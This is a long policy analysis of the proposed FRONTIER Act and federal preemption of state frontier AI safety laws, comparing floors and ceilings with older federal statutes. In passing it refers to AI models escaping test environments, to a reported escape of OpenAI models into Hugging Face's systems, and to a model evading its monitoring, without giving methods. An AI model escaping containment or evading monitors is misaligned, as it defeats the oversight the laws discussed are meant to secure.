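Holding out also helps Democrats who like the state laws, because those laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. Once New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect in January, companies will have to comply with them until Congress passes a federal law, which gives companies more reason than these Democrats to want a quick settlement. Kern also expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modeled on those two laws, since Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape them. Democrats may therefore be able to ask for provisions such as independent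 audits without giving up much in return.

Trump will be president for the whole of the 120th Congress. Unless Democrats can find enough Republicans to override a veto, they can only pass laws that he is willing to sign or let take effect without his signature. He wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, so preemption is the most obvious thing they can offer him. A bill without it could pass both chambers and still not become law, though Democrats could perhaps campaign on it in 2028.

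Democrats who said in September that AI was too urgent for a recess would also have trouble explaining why it could wait until 2029. Fiefia argued against freezing state laws by saying that three years is a lifetime in AI, but the same argument applies almost as well to two more years without federal laws.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI offers a middle course between the two positions. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something*, a July commentary, that the June draft is the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. On this view, the sensible course is to keep the federal duties and bargain over how many state laws to give up. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly expects that the election could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state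 laws.

Nobody knows how little preemption Trump would accept. His administration seems to have become more interested in safety. Bullock describes a remarkable change in what its officials said and did after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before that, the White House had mostly dismissed such risks and dealt with AI safety by trying to preempt state laws. Trump can also be unpredictable on AI. In June, days after Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in major AI companies, Trump said he would meet the companies to discuss giving the public a share.

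Public opinion might also make a veto politically risky. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. But a president could sign a weak bill and say he had provided them, and we can't tell from support for guardrails whether people want Washington or their own state to write them.

Democrats have the strongest reason to bargain over catastrophic risk, where states lack the federal government's expertise and would struggle to shut down a model that runs across the country. If they refuse a deal on catastrophic risk, they keep the state reporting rules but go without federal powers that no state can replace. They have much less reason to trade away laws on chatbots, hiring or housing, which states can enforce themselves.

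## What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states and put in their place

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones. Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The bill would displace far fewer state laws than the June draft it grew out of. But its preemption clause has no end date, and some companies could escape state duties without taking on the matching federal ones.

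### What the June draft would have displaced

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4 to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Section 121 of the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

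The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws more than any other state laws.

The draft's text mostly supports the Future of Privacy Forum's view. It defined development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds, and those decisions are the main subject of the safety frameworks that the three states require. It also barred states from keeping such laws in effect, so it covered existing laws. The draft did not restrict rules about what happens after deployment, so states might have kept that part of their laws. California, for example, could perhaps have kept requiring reports of accidents involving released models.

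"Federalizing" the three frontier laws meant moving the states' standards into federal law, so California could not have kept enforcing its own version. Confusion about this may come from the sponsors' vocabulary. In a Q&A on the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan listed the three laws under "federalize" and others under "preempt."

The laws listed under "preempt" had little to do with catastrophes. One was AB 2013, which covers training data, and another was part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have replaced the watermarking requirement with voluntary federal standards.

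### Three tiers of federal duties

The July bill keeps the draft's part on frontier models and leaves out its sections on schools, workers and research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
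| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

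The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

Much of this will look familiar to a company that already complies with the state laws, but the federal rules for frameworks could be stricter, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them. States have had trouble holding frameworks to a minimum standard. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a document that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

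The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include any loss of control over a model, whereas the state laws include only those that cause death or injury. The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems would probably have qualified, though the bill does not define "loss of control." The Canary Institute wants Congress to add a definition that clearly covers escapes from a test environment. It also points out that the bill gives the government no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas after it receives a report.

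### Audits, verifiers and emergency orders

The yearly audit of large developers closely resembles Illinois's: it checks whether the company followed its own framework.

An IVO has a harder job, because it has to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The process would go like this:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends an assessment to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommended fixes.
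2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original assessment, the company sends the department a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the assessment.

The company would choose and pay its IVO, as it does its auditor. But the department would license IVOs and could revoke the license of any that did poor work or lost its independence from the industry.

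An IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not explain how to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would leave the first decision to release a dangerous model with companies that have a strong incentive to release it. An IVO would review that decision for the largest developers, but nobody would check it for companies in the lower tiers.

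The bill also does not clearly fine a company that declines to follow its IVO's recommendations. The fines in that section cover violations such as failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or failing to respond. The department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and in an extreme case it could use the bill's emergency power.

That power would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The order would last up to 45 days, during which the company could have a hearing at which the government would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding on the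 current facts. Courts could review final orders but could block a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The state frontier laws contain nothing like this. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To show why a company might want that limit, Bullock describes how the administration used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. An administration might still get around the bill by giving some other reason for a restriction.

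### What state attorneys general would keep

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers and IVOs send to the department. They could then sue developers in their own right for breaking the federal rules on transparency, audits, incidents and IVOs. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a large developer that went 30 days without publishing a framework could owe $30 million.

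The federal government would have priority in enforcement. A state would normally have to give notice before suing, and the U.S. Attorney General could join the case. If the U.S. Attorney General sued first, a state could not sue over the same violations. If the state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. States could not enforce an emergency order.

States could still punish a company for ignoring its own safety framework, even if the federal administration was not interested in doing so, but they could no longer decide what the framework had to contain.

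The bill provides no money for any of this, apart from fees to cover developer registration. It drops the June draft's funding for CAISI and gives the powers planned for that office to an under secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote. If Congress did not fund the new office separately, the government might not gain the expertise the bill promises.

### Section 9, clause by clause

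Section 9(b) would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- **Transparency:** what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, including their policies for managing it, the results of their tests, and details of a model's training or capabilities that bear on it
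- **Auditing:** outside audits, certifications and other checks on how developers manage catastrophic risk, including requirements to give an assessor access to models or data
- **Incident reporting:** reports to governments about safety or security incidents involving an AI model

A state law outside these areas would stand unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal one. A state could apparently require developers to be able to shut their models down, because that is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. Whistleblower protection also seems to fall outside all three areas, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive. The July bill, unlike the June draft, does not protect employees who report a danger, so an employee in a state without such protections could be fired for reporting one through the new federal channel.

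The bill does not define "substantive." The word might leave room for formalities, such as requiring a company to send the state a copy of its federal report.

Section 9(c) then lists four kinds of state law that the section does not affect:

1. Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.
2. Rules on how deployers and users employ AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.
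3. Laws specifically about protecting minors from harms that arise from the use of AI, including rules on self-harm, sexual content and age checks.
4. Rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The exception for minors leaves states more power than the others do. Unlike the exception for deployment, it can cover rules that put duties on developers. A state could therefore require a developer to retrain a chatbot that encouraged children to hurt themselves.

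The July bill protects lawsuits less explicitly than the June draft, which expressly preserved remedies under state common law. The July bill does not mention those remedies, so someone injured by a model would have to rely on the exception for generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence law should qualify, since it applies to everybody. Separately from section 9, section 5 would bar some lawsuits under both state and federal law. If a catastrophe occurred, victims could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model unless they could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

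The FRONTIER Act defines a developer broadly, as anybody who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless they only deploy it. The definition has no threshold for computing power or revenue. The three subject areas have "frontier AI" in their headings, but the text beneath refers to "an AI model."

Suppose a small company makes a model that reads mammograms, and a state requires the company to report dangerous errors to the health department. The company could argue that Congress has preempted the rule, because the errors are "safety or security incidents involving an AI model." If that argument succeeded, no federal incident report would replace the state one, since the model is far too small to be a frontier model. The state could reply that the heading limits the clause to frontier AI, and that the rest of the paragraph is about catastrophic harm. The state has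 the better argument, and I think most drafters would agree, but ARI has good reason to worry that the wording could preempt laws that protect patients and consumers.

### Two meanings of "new"

Whether the bill would displace the three existing frontier laws depends on the meaning of "new." If it means later, states could keep enforcing the duties they already had but could not add more after the federal law passed. If it means additional, states could not require anything beyond federal law, even under laws they had already passed.

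Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and describes it as taking precedence over new state laws, which suggests that existing laws would stay in force. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The June draft forbade states to "continue in effect" the laws it covered, and the July bill drops those words. The July bill still uses the word "enforce", but that could refer only to laws that a state passes later, despite the ban.

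The sponsors seem to have intended the second meaning. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. All three already existed in some form, and it would be odd to aim a clause at them but leave them in force. In their press release, the sponsors also promised a "uniform national standard," which companies would not have if three states kept their own rules.

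But a summary is not part of the law, and a judge who found the text clear could ignore the summary. If "new" means later, companies would have to obey the federal rules and three sets of state rules, though the states' provisions for accepting federal compliance would remove some of the duplication. If "new" means additional, states would lose almost all their frontier rules. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence that names the laws it means to displace or sets a cutoff date.

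### Five state rules under the clause

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53's published framework | Preempted for three years | Preempted if "new" means additional |
| Illinois SB 315's yearly audit | Probably preempted for three years | Preempted if "new" means additional; disputed even if it means later |
| California AB 2013's training-data disclosures | Preempted for three years, according to the sponsors | Probably kept |
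| Connecticut's chatbot rules for minors | Uncertain | Kept |
| Connecticut's notice duty for employers | Kept | Kept |

SB 53 works mainly by requiring developers to disclose information, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Its requirement to publish a framework falls squarely within the transparency area, and no exception covers it. But SB 53 also penalizes a company that fails to follow its framework, which is different from failing to disclose one. California could try to keep that penalty, though it would be awkward on its own because the state could no longer require companies to publish a framework.

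The Illinois audit falls just as clearly within the auditing area, but its timing raises an extra problem. Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027 and "new" meant after the bill passed, Illinois would argue that the duty was old because the legislature had already enacted it, while a developer would argue that it was new because no company had yet had to hire an auditor. The dispute would matter less for developers in the upper two tiers, because they would face a very similar federal audit.

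AB 2013 fares much better under the July bill than it would have under the June version. The July bill would preempt state rules on training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and California requires developers to document all kinds of training data. A developer might argue that AB 2013 relates to catastrophic risk because a list of biology datasets helps outsiders assess the risk of a biological weapon, but that would be a strained reading of a law about training data in general. California's watermarking rules should survive too.

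The clause would not apply to Connecticut's ban on romantic chatbots for minors, because the ban isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The exception for minors would matter more for Utah's failed HB 286, because the bill's child-harm reports are incident reports, which the exception would probably protect.

Connecticut's duty to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs applies to companies as employers and is unrelated to catastrophic risk. An employer that counted as a developer under section 9 because it had built its own AI model would still have to give the notice. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft included a federal notice requirement for such layoffs, but the July bill does not.

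### A company that falls between the thresholds

The state laws measure a frontier developer's size only by whether its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The bill uses both revenue and AI spending over three years, and a company has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

A company with an established business might earn $600 million a year, have trained one frontier model, and have spent $800 million on AI development over the past 36 months. In California it would be a large frontier developer, so it would have to publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. In Illinois it would also need a yearly audit from 2028.

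Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company easily passes the $50 million revenue test but falls $200 million short of the $1 billion spending test. It would owe the federal government only incident reports and reports on new models. If "new" means additional, state law could no longer require the company to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and federal law would not require either. If "new" means later, the company would keep its existing state duties, but no other state could impose similar ones.

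Other companies would face stricter rules than they do now:

| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established business with one frontier model | $600 million | $800 million | Large developer | Lowest tier |
| Start-up with few customers | $20 million | $3 billion | Not a large developer | Large developer |
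| Research lab with nothing to sell | None | $12 billion | Not a large developer | Lowest tier |

The start-up's three years of revenue add up to $60 million, just enough to pass the federal test. The Canary Institute welcomed the bill partly because it would cover a research lab with no revenue, which the June draft would have exempted. But the lab would have only the most basic duties, even though it spends more than enough for the top tier. King considers this a loophole and suggests that passing either test should make a developer "very large." The same change to the middle tier would close the gap for the $600 million company as well.

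The Commerce Department could not fix either problem by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, more models could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and states could not impose their own transparency, audit or reporting rules.

The act could also leave a gap between the end of state enforcement and the start of federal requirements. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the preemption clause would apply that day because it has no delayed start. The department would have until late December to write its rules and set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would not have to publish federal frameworks or hire auditors until July 2028. The largest would have a year to hire an IVO after the department licensed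 the first one with room for clients, and ARI expects the market for IVOs to take years to develop. If "new" means additional, California would lose the power to enforce its framework rule a year before the federal rule began. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but nobody could fine them for not following them.

### Bullock's criticism and how far the July bill answers it

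Bullock objected to the June draft mainly because he thought judges would read "specifically regulating" development more broadly than its sponsors expected. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase. He thought courts would probably look at what a state law did in practice, as the Supreme Court did in a 2012 slaughterhouse case. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses because it worked like one. By the same logic, a chatbot law written for operators would regulate development if retraining a model were the only way to comply.

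On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules, and it might have displaced Idaho's chatbot law. Bullock was even more concerned about laws that did not exist yet. He expected AI's dangers to grow and states to respond between 2027 and 2029 with measures that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, many of which the draft would have blocked.

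He was willing to accept some preemption, and called it "a very reasonable compromise" to give up state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that. It preempts state rules on three listed subjects instead of all of AI development, which removes most of the threat to the Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws. King reports that Bullock has since called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," and that Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later attacked Anthropic's draft, found it "meaningfully better" than the June version.

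The new bill only partly addresses Bullock's worry about future laws. States could still respond to new dangers with laws outside the three subjects. But if audits turned out to be too weak, a state could not strengthen them, and the restriction would not expire after three years. Bullock had also complained that the June draft protected only whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law, when a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. The new bill removed that protection entirely. The emergency power partly addresses his complaint that the draft did not make companies act on bad assessments, but it applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

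The Canary Institute also points out that nothing in the bill makes preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a company persuaded a court to strike down the federal transparency rules, perhaps as a violation of free speech, the ban on state transparency rules could remain. Congress could prevent this by providing that preemption ends if the federal duties do.

The sponsors' answer to critics is that the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies," in the words of Trahan's summary. That is accurate about the subjects the bill covers but less so about companies, because the bill restricts state rules for every AI developer but puts most of its own duties on a small number of them. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, presents that as an advantage, arguing that start-ups should be able to build new products without "unnecessary federal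 red tape," and a company with a small model has little need for a catastrophic-risk audit. His argument is much weaker for the $600 million company, which has trained a frontier model and which three states consider large enough to regulate.

Peters said he had supported the June draft so that researchers and advocates could help improve it, and that the process had worked. Subramanyam, another Democratic cosponsor, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but called AI a "four-alarm fire" and wanted something that could pass and that a president would sign. Trahan has since proposed changing the part that critics disliked most, so that stronger state laws would survive.

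## Whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum

Congress could impose the same duties on AI developers as either a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets a ceiling for state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but Trahan now wants to change that ceiling to a floor.

### Trahan's November revisions

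On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would convert the preemption clause to "floor preemption," Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal act would leave more protective state laws in force and preempt weaker ones. Preempting the weaker laws would change little, because companies would have to meet the higher federal standard anyway.

The other changes would strengthen federal oversight. Broadband Breakfast lists wider independent verification, authority for federal officials to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model only when a catastrophe is imminent, so the authority to order corrections could let officials act on a verifier's warning much earlier. The new office would also give the system a firmer institutional base.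 *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that a single line in the July bill's definitions creates the under secretary who would run most of the system.

Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, and the effect of a clause like this depends on its exact wording. There is also no public sign that Obernolte supports the change. Trahan outlined the revisions separately from him, and the sponsors' July summary of the bill promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A floor would give up much of that uniformity. But Obernolte has compromised on preemption before. The sponsors narrowed the June draft's preemption of state law in response to feedback they gathered over seven weeks,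 according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

A federal floor has some Republican support. On the same day as Trahan's announcement, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government a targeted emergency power over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Maloy is only one Republican, however, and this bill has no published text either.

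Senate negotiators were moving in the other direction in September. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A bill with tough federal powers can therefore set either a minimum or a maximum. A member who wants strict rules for developers has to decide separately whether states can go further.

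### What counts as more protective

If stronger state laws survive, somebody has to decide which ones are stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who that would be. The answer would matter even for California's SB 53, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used as a model. The July bill is stronger than SB 53 in some respects and weaker in others:

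| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | More protective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable in every case | Federal |
| Yearly outside audit | None | Required of large developers | Federal |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that pass both a revenue test and a $1 billion spending test | Depends on the company |
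| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | California |

A judge who compared the two laws as wholes might well find the federal one stronger and set SB 53 aside. Neither law would then require the $600 million company described earlier to publish a framework. If the judge compared the laws rule by rule, California would keep its framework requirement for that company and lose only its slower reporting deadline. Trahan's next text needs to specify which comparison courts should make, because the two methods would produce very different floors.

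Even a single state rule can be hard to classify as more or less protective than a federal one. Suppose a state required developers to publish exactly how a model had evaded its monitoring. Outside researchers could then check the company's account, but criminals could also learn how to repeat the method. A statute that merely used the words "more protective" would leave whoever applied it to decide whether publication protects people better than a confidential federal report, which is a question of security policy.

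### How older federal laws handle stricter states

Congress has faced this problem before, and it has chosen different judges in different fields.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis for federal rules on the privacy of medical records. A state law applies alongside those rules unless it is "contrary" to them, a test much like conflict preemption. A contrary state law still applies if it protects the privacy of health information and is "more stringent" than the federal rule. Under the regulations, a state law can be more stringent by, for example, restricting disclosure further, giving patients greater access to their own records, or requiring more detailed record-keeping.

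Many state rules never reach the second step. Federal rules generally give a hospital 30 days to hand over a copy of a patient's records, while California gives it 15. A hospital that always responds within 15 days obeys both. Hospitals' lawyers make most of these comparisons, and courts correct mistakes if somebody sues.

An AI law could follow HIPAA and list what makes a state rule stronger, such as a shorter deadline, coverage of more companies or a more independent auditor. The list would be harder to write than it was for medical privacy, where restricting disclosure usually protects people more. In AI safety, secrecy can prevent misuse of a model, but it can also hide a company's negligence.

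Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers the privacy of bank customers, a state law is not inconsistent with the act if it gives customers more protection. A federal agency decides whether a state law meets that test, either on its own initiative or in response to a petition. Congress first assigned the job to the Federal Trade Commission and later moved it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

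An agency can give every company the same answer without waiting for lawsuits in several courts, but the answer may depend on who runs the agency. For AI, the obvious choice would be Trahan's Office of AI Security. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge. Through that appointee, an administration that wants to displace state AI laws would decide which ones were good enough to stay in force. Democrats who want a real federal minimum therefore have a strong reason to give the decision to courts, or at least to let states challenge the agency's answer in court.

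California's experience under that act also shows that a floor in one statute may not protect states from a ceiling in another. In 2003 the state passed a financial privacy law that went well beyond the federal one. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which has its own preemption clause, displaced part of California's rule on sharing information among affiliated companies. If Congress passes several AI bills, a floor in the frontier bill may not protect a state law from a preemption clause in a bill on privacy or children's safety.

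The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but makes an exception for California, which regulated car emissions before Congress did. California must determine that its standards are "in the aggregate" at least as protective as the federal ones, so they can be weaker on one pollutant and stronger on another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant a waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need separate standards for "compelling and extraordinary conditions," or that the standards conflict with certain federal requirements. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write their own.

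A federal AI law could follow this arrangement by letting one state exceed the federal rules and letting the others choose between the two versions. This would suit companies worried about complying with fifty sets of rules, since they would never face more than two. But it would be politically awkward, because Republicans already complain that California makes laws for the rest of the country.

Waivers can also change with elections. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases in 2008 and granted it in 2009 under a new president. It withdrew part of another in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three more, and California sued. Carmakers plan their models years ahead and can perhaps tolerate such long disputes. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a state's rule on a new danger could be out of date before the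 federal government approved it.

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 sets a maximum. It displaces state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception," and it leaves general laws, such as those on fraud, in place. California had passed a law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, that banned most commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and let companies email people until they opted out, so California's ban never applied.

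New York and Illinois could lose parts of their frontier laws almost as quickly if Congress passed a ceiling early in 2027. CAN-SPAM also shows how exceptions to preemption can lead to litigation. Courts have disagreed for years about which false statements fall under its exception for "falsity or deception." One federal appeals court decided in 2006 that a state could not punish immaterial errors in an email's header, and a California court later read the exception more broadly. The FRONTIER Act's exceptions for child safety and for rules on deployment would probably produce similar lawsuits.

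HIPAA looks like the best of these models for a frontier AI floor. It compares individual rules and does not require a president's appointees to approve each state law. It would work only if Congress wrote the criteria carefully, and companies operating nationwide would still have to pay lawyers to compare state laws.

### A 72-hour report under a 15-day federal rule

Suppose federal law gave a developer 15 days to report a safety incident and a state gave it 72 hours. (In fact, the federal FRONTIER Act sets 72 hours, and California sets 15 days.) A developer that learns on Monday morning that its model has escaped a test environment can obey both laws by sending both governments a report by Thursday morning.

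A federal floor would leave the state's shorter reporting deadline in force. A ceiling would displace it, even though the developer could easily have met it. Under either, a company might also argue that Congress chose 15 days so that developers could investigate before reporting, and that the shorter deadline obstructs that purpose. A law that sets a floor could rule out most of that argument with one sentence stating that the federal deadline is a minimum requirement and that states may set shorter ones.

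Suppose the state also wants to know how the model escaped, and federal law keeps those details confidential. Whether the developer may share them with the state depends on whom the federal rule binds. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the rule requires the under secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but it does not forbid a developer from telling a state.

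| What the state requires | What federal law requires | Can the developer obey both? | Likely result under a floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A report within 72 hours | A report within 15 days | Yes, by reporting within 72 hours | The state's deadline survives |
| The details, sent privately to the state | Federal officials must keep them confidential | Yes | The state's duty probably survives |
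| The details, published online | Federal officials must keep them confidential | Yes, but publication may defeat the purpose of confidentiality | A court might displace the duty to publish |
| The details, sent privately to the state | The developer must not share them outside the federal government | No | The duty to share details gives way |

Even in the last case, the developer could tell the state within 72 hours that an incident had happened. Federal law would preempt only the demand for details, and a court should leave the rest of the state's law in force if it can work without that demand.

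Congress could avoid most of this trouble by having the federal government share the information with states. The July bill already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive federal incident reports. If those reports contained the details and states had to protect them, a state would have less reason to ask the company for them again.

### Alan Butler's proposal

At the December 1 panel, Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, proposed that Congress find the strongest protections the states have established and match them in national law. A strong enough federal law could then serve as a common standard, and courts would use ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct disagreements between state and federal requirements, Keith reports.

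For frontier developers, this would mean roughly Illinois's audits, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, and the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois. States could still add requirements. If a company challenged a state's law, the court would only have to decide whether it conflicted with the federal law, not which law was better.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan made a similar case for the June draft, but that draft would have suspended the states' own versions, which Butler would leave in force.

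Under Butler's proposal, it is not always obvious which protection Congress should match. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions was much stricter than its 2026 replacement, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Congress would have to choose between the stricter law, which Colorado abandoned before it took effect, and the weaker replacement. Conflict preemption is also unpredictable, because a company could argue that uniformity was one of the act's aims and that every additional state duty frustrates that aim. Butler's approach would be safer with a clause stating that the act does not aim to make state laws uniform.

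Butler also questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. A federal law that matched the strongest state law would achieve little if no federal agency could enforce it, which is a good reason to keep state enforcement as well.

### Whether a floor keeps the patchwork

Industry objects that a federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Schruers wants one harmonized national approach, which a floor would not provide once any state went further. Developers would still have to follow the current state rules and would gain a federal regulator. A large state could also still set the practice for the whole country.

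Supporters of a federal minimum answer that a strict one would remove most of the reasons for states to exceed it. State legislators wrote laws on frontier AI largely because Congress had not. If federal law already required audits, quick incident reports and whistleblower protection, a legislator in Ohio would gain little by sponsoring a bill that repeated those requirements.

The record elsewhere only partly supports this. The federal rules on bank privacy were fairly weak, and California went beyond them within four years. HIPAA's rules are more demanding, yet many states still have stricter ones for especially sensitive information, such as HIV test results. Illinois added audit requirements after California and New York had passed frontier AI laws. A high federal minimum would probably reduce the number of additional state laws but not stop them, particularly after an accident of a kind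 the federal rules did not address.

The objection to a federal minimum is strongest when it concerns duplicate paperwork. A company can meet several deadlines by meeting the shortest, but it cannot merge three forms that have different questions and go to different offices. Congress could let states demand more while requiring them to accept the federal report for everything it already covers. The three state frontier laws already provide for something like this, so the states might not resist. Such a rule would remove much of the cost without lowering any state's standards, though it would not help a company that mainly fears what a state legislature might do next year.

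### Sunsets and limits by subject

Negotiators who cannot agree on a floor or a ceiling could limit how long a ceiling lasts or how much it covers. Obernolte and Trahan tried a broad but temporary clause in June and a narrow but permanent one in July. A ceiling that was both narrow and temporary would restrict states less than either of those.

A sunset, which is an expiration date written into the law, lets states recover their powers if Congress does nothing, but Congress has made temporary limits on states permanent at least twice. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it restricted state laws on several aspects of credit reporting until 2004, and it made those restrictions permanent just before they expired. Two examples do not establish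 a rule, but a three-year ceiling on state AI laws could also become permanent.

States could bargain for a ceiling that takes effect only once the federal duties are in force and ends if the Commerce Department later stops enforcing them. The delayed start would close the gap that the July bill leaves. Companies would also have a reason to want the federal system to work, because they would lose their protection from state laws if it failed.

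Proposals that limit preemption by subject differ in how they treat state laws on subjects they don't mention. The White House framework would preempt broadly and exempt some fields, including child safety and fraud. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is more limited. Some of its titles contain preemption provisions, but none would displace generally applicable laws, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. States would have more freedom to respond to unforeseen harms from AI under Blackburn's approach, because it would preempt state laws only on subjects that Congress had named.

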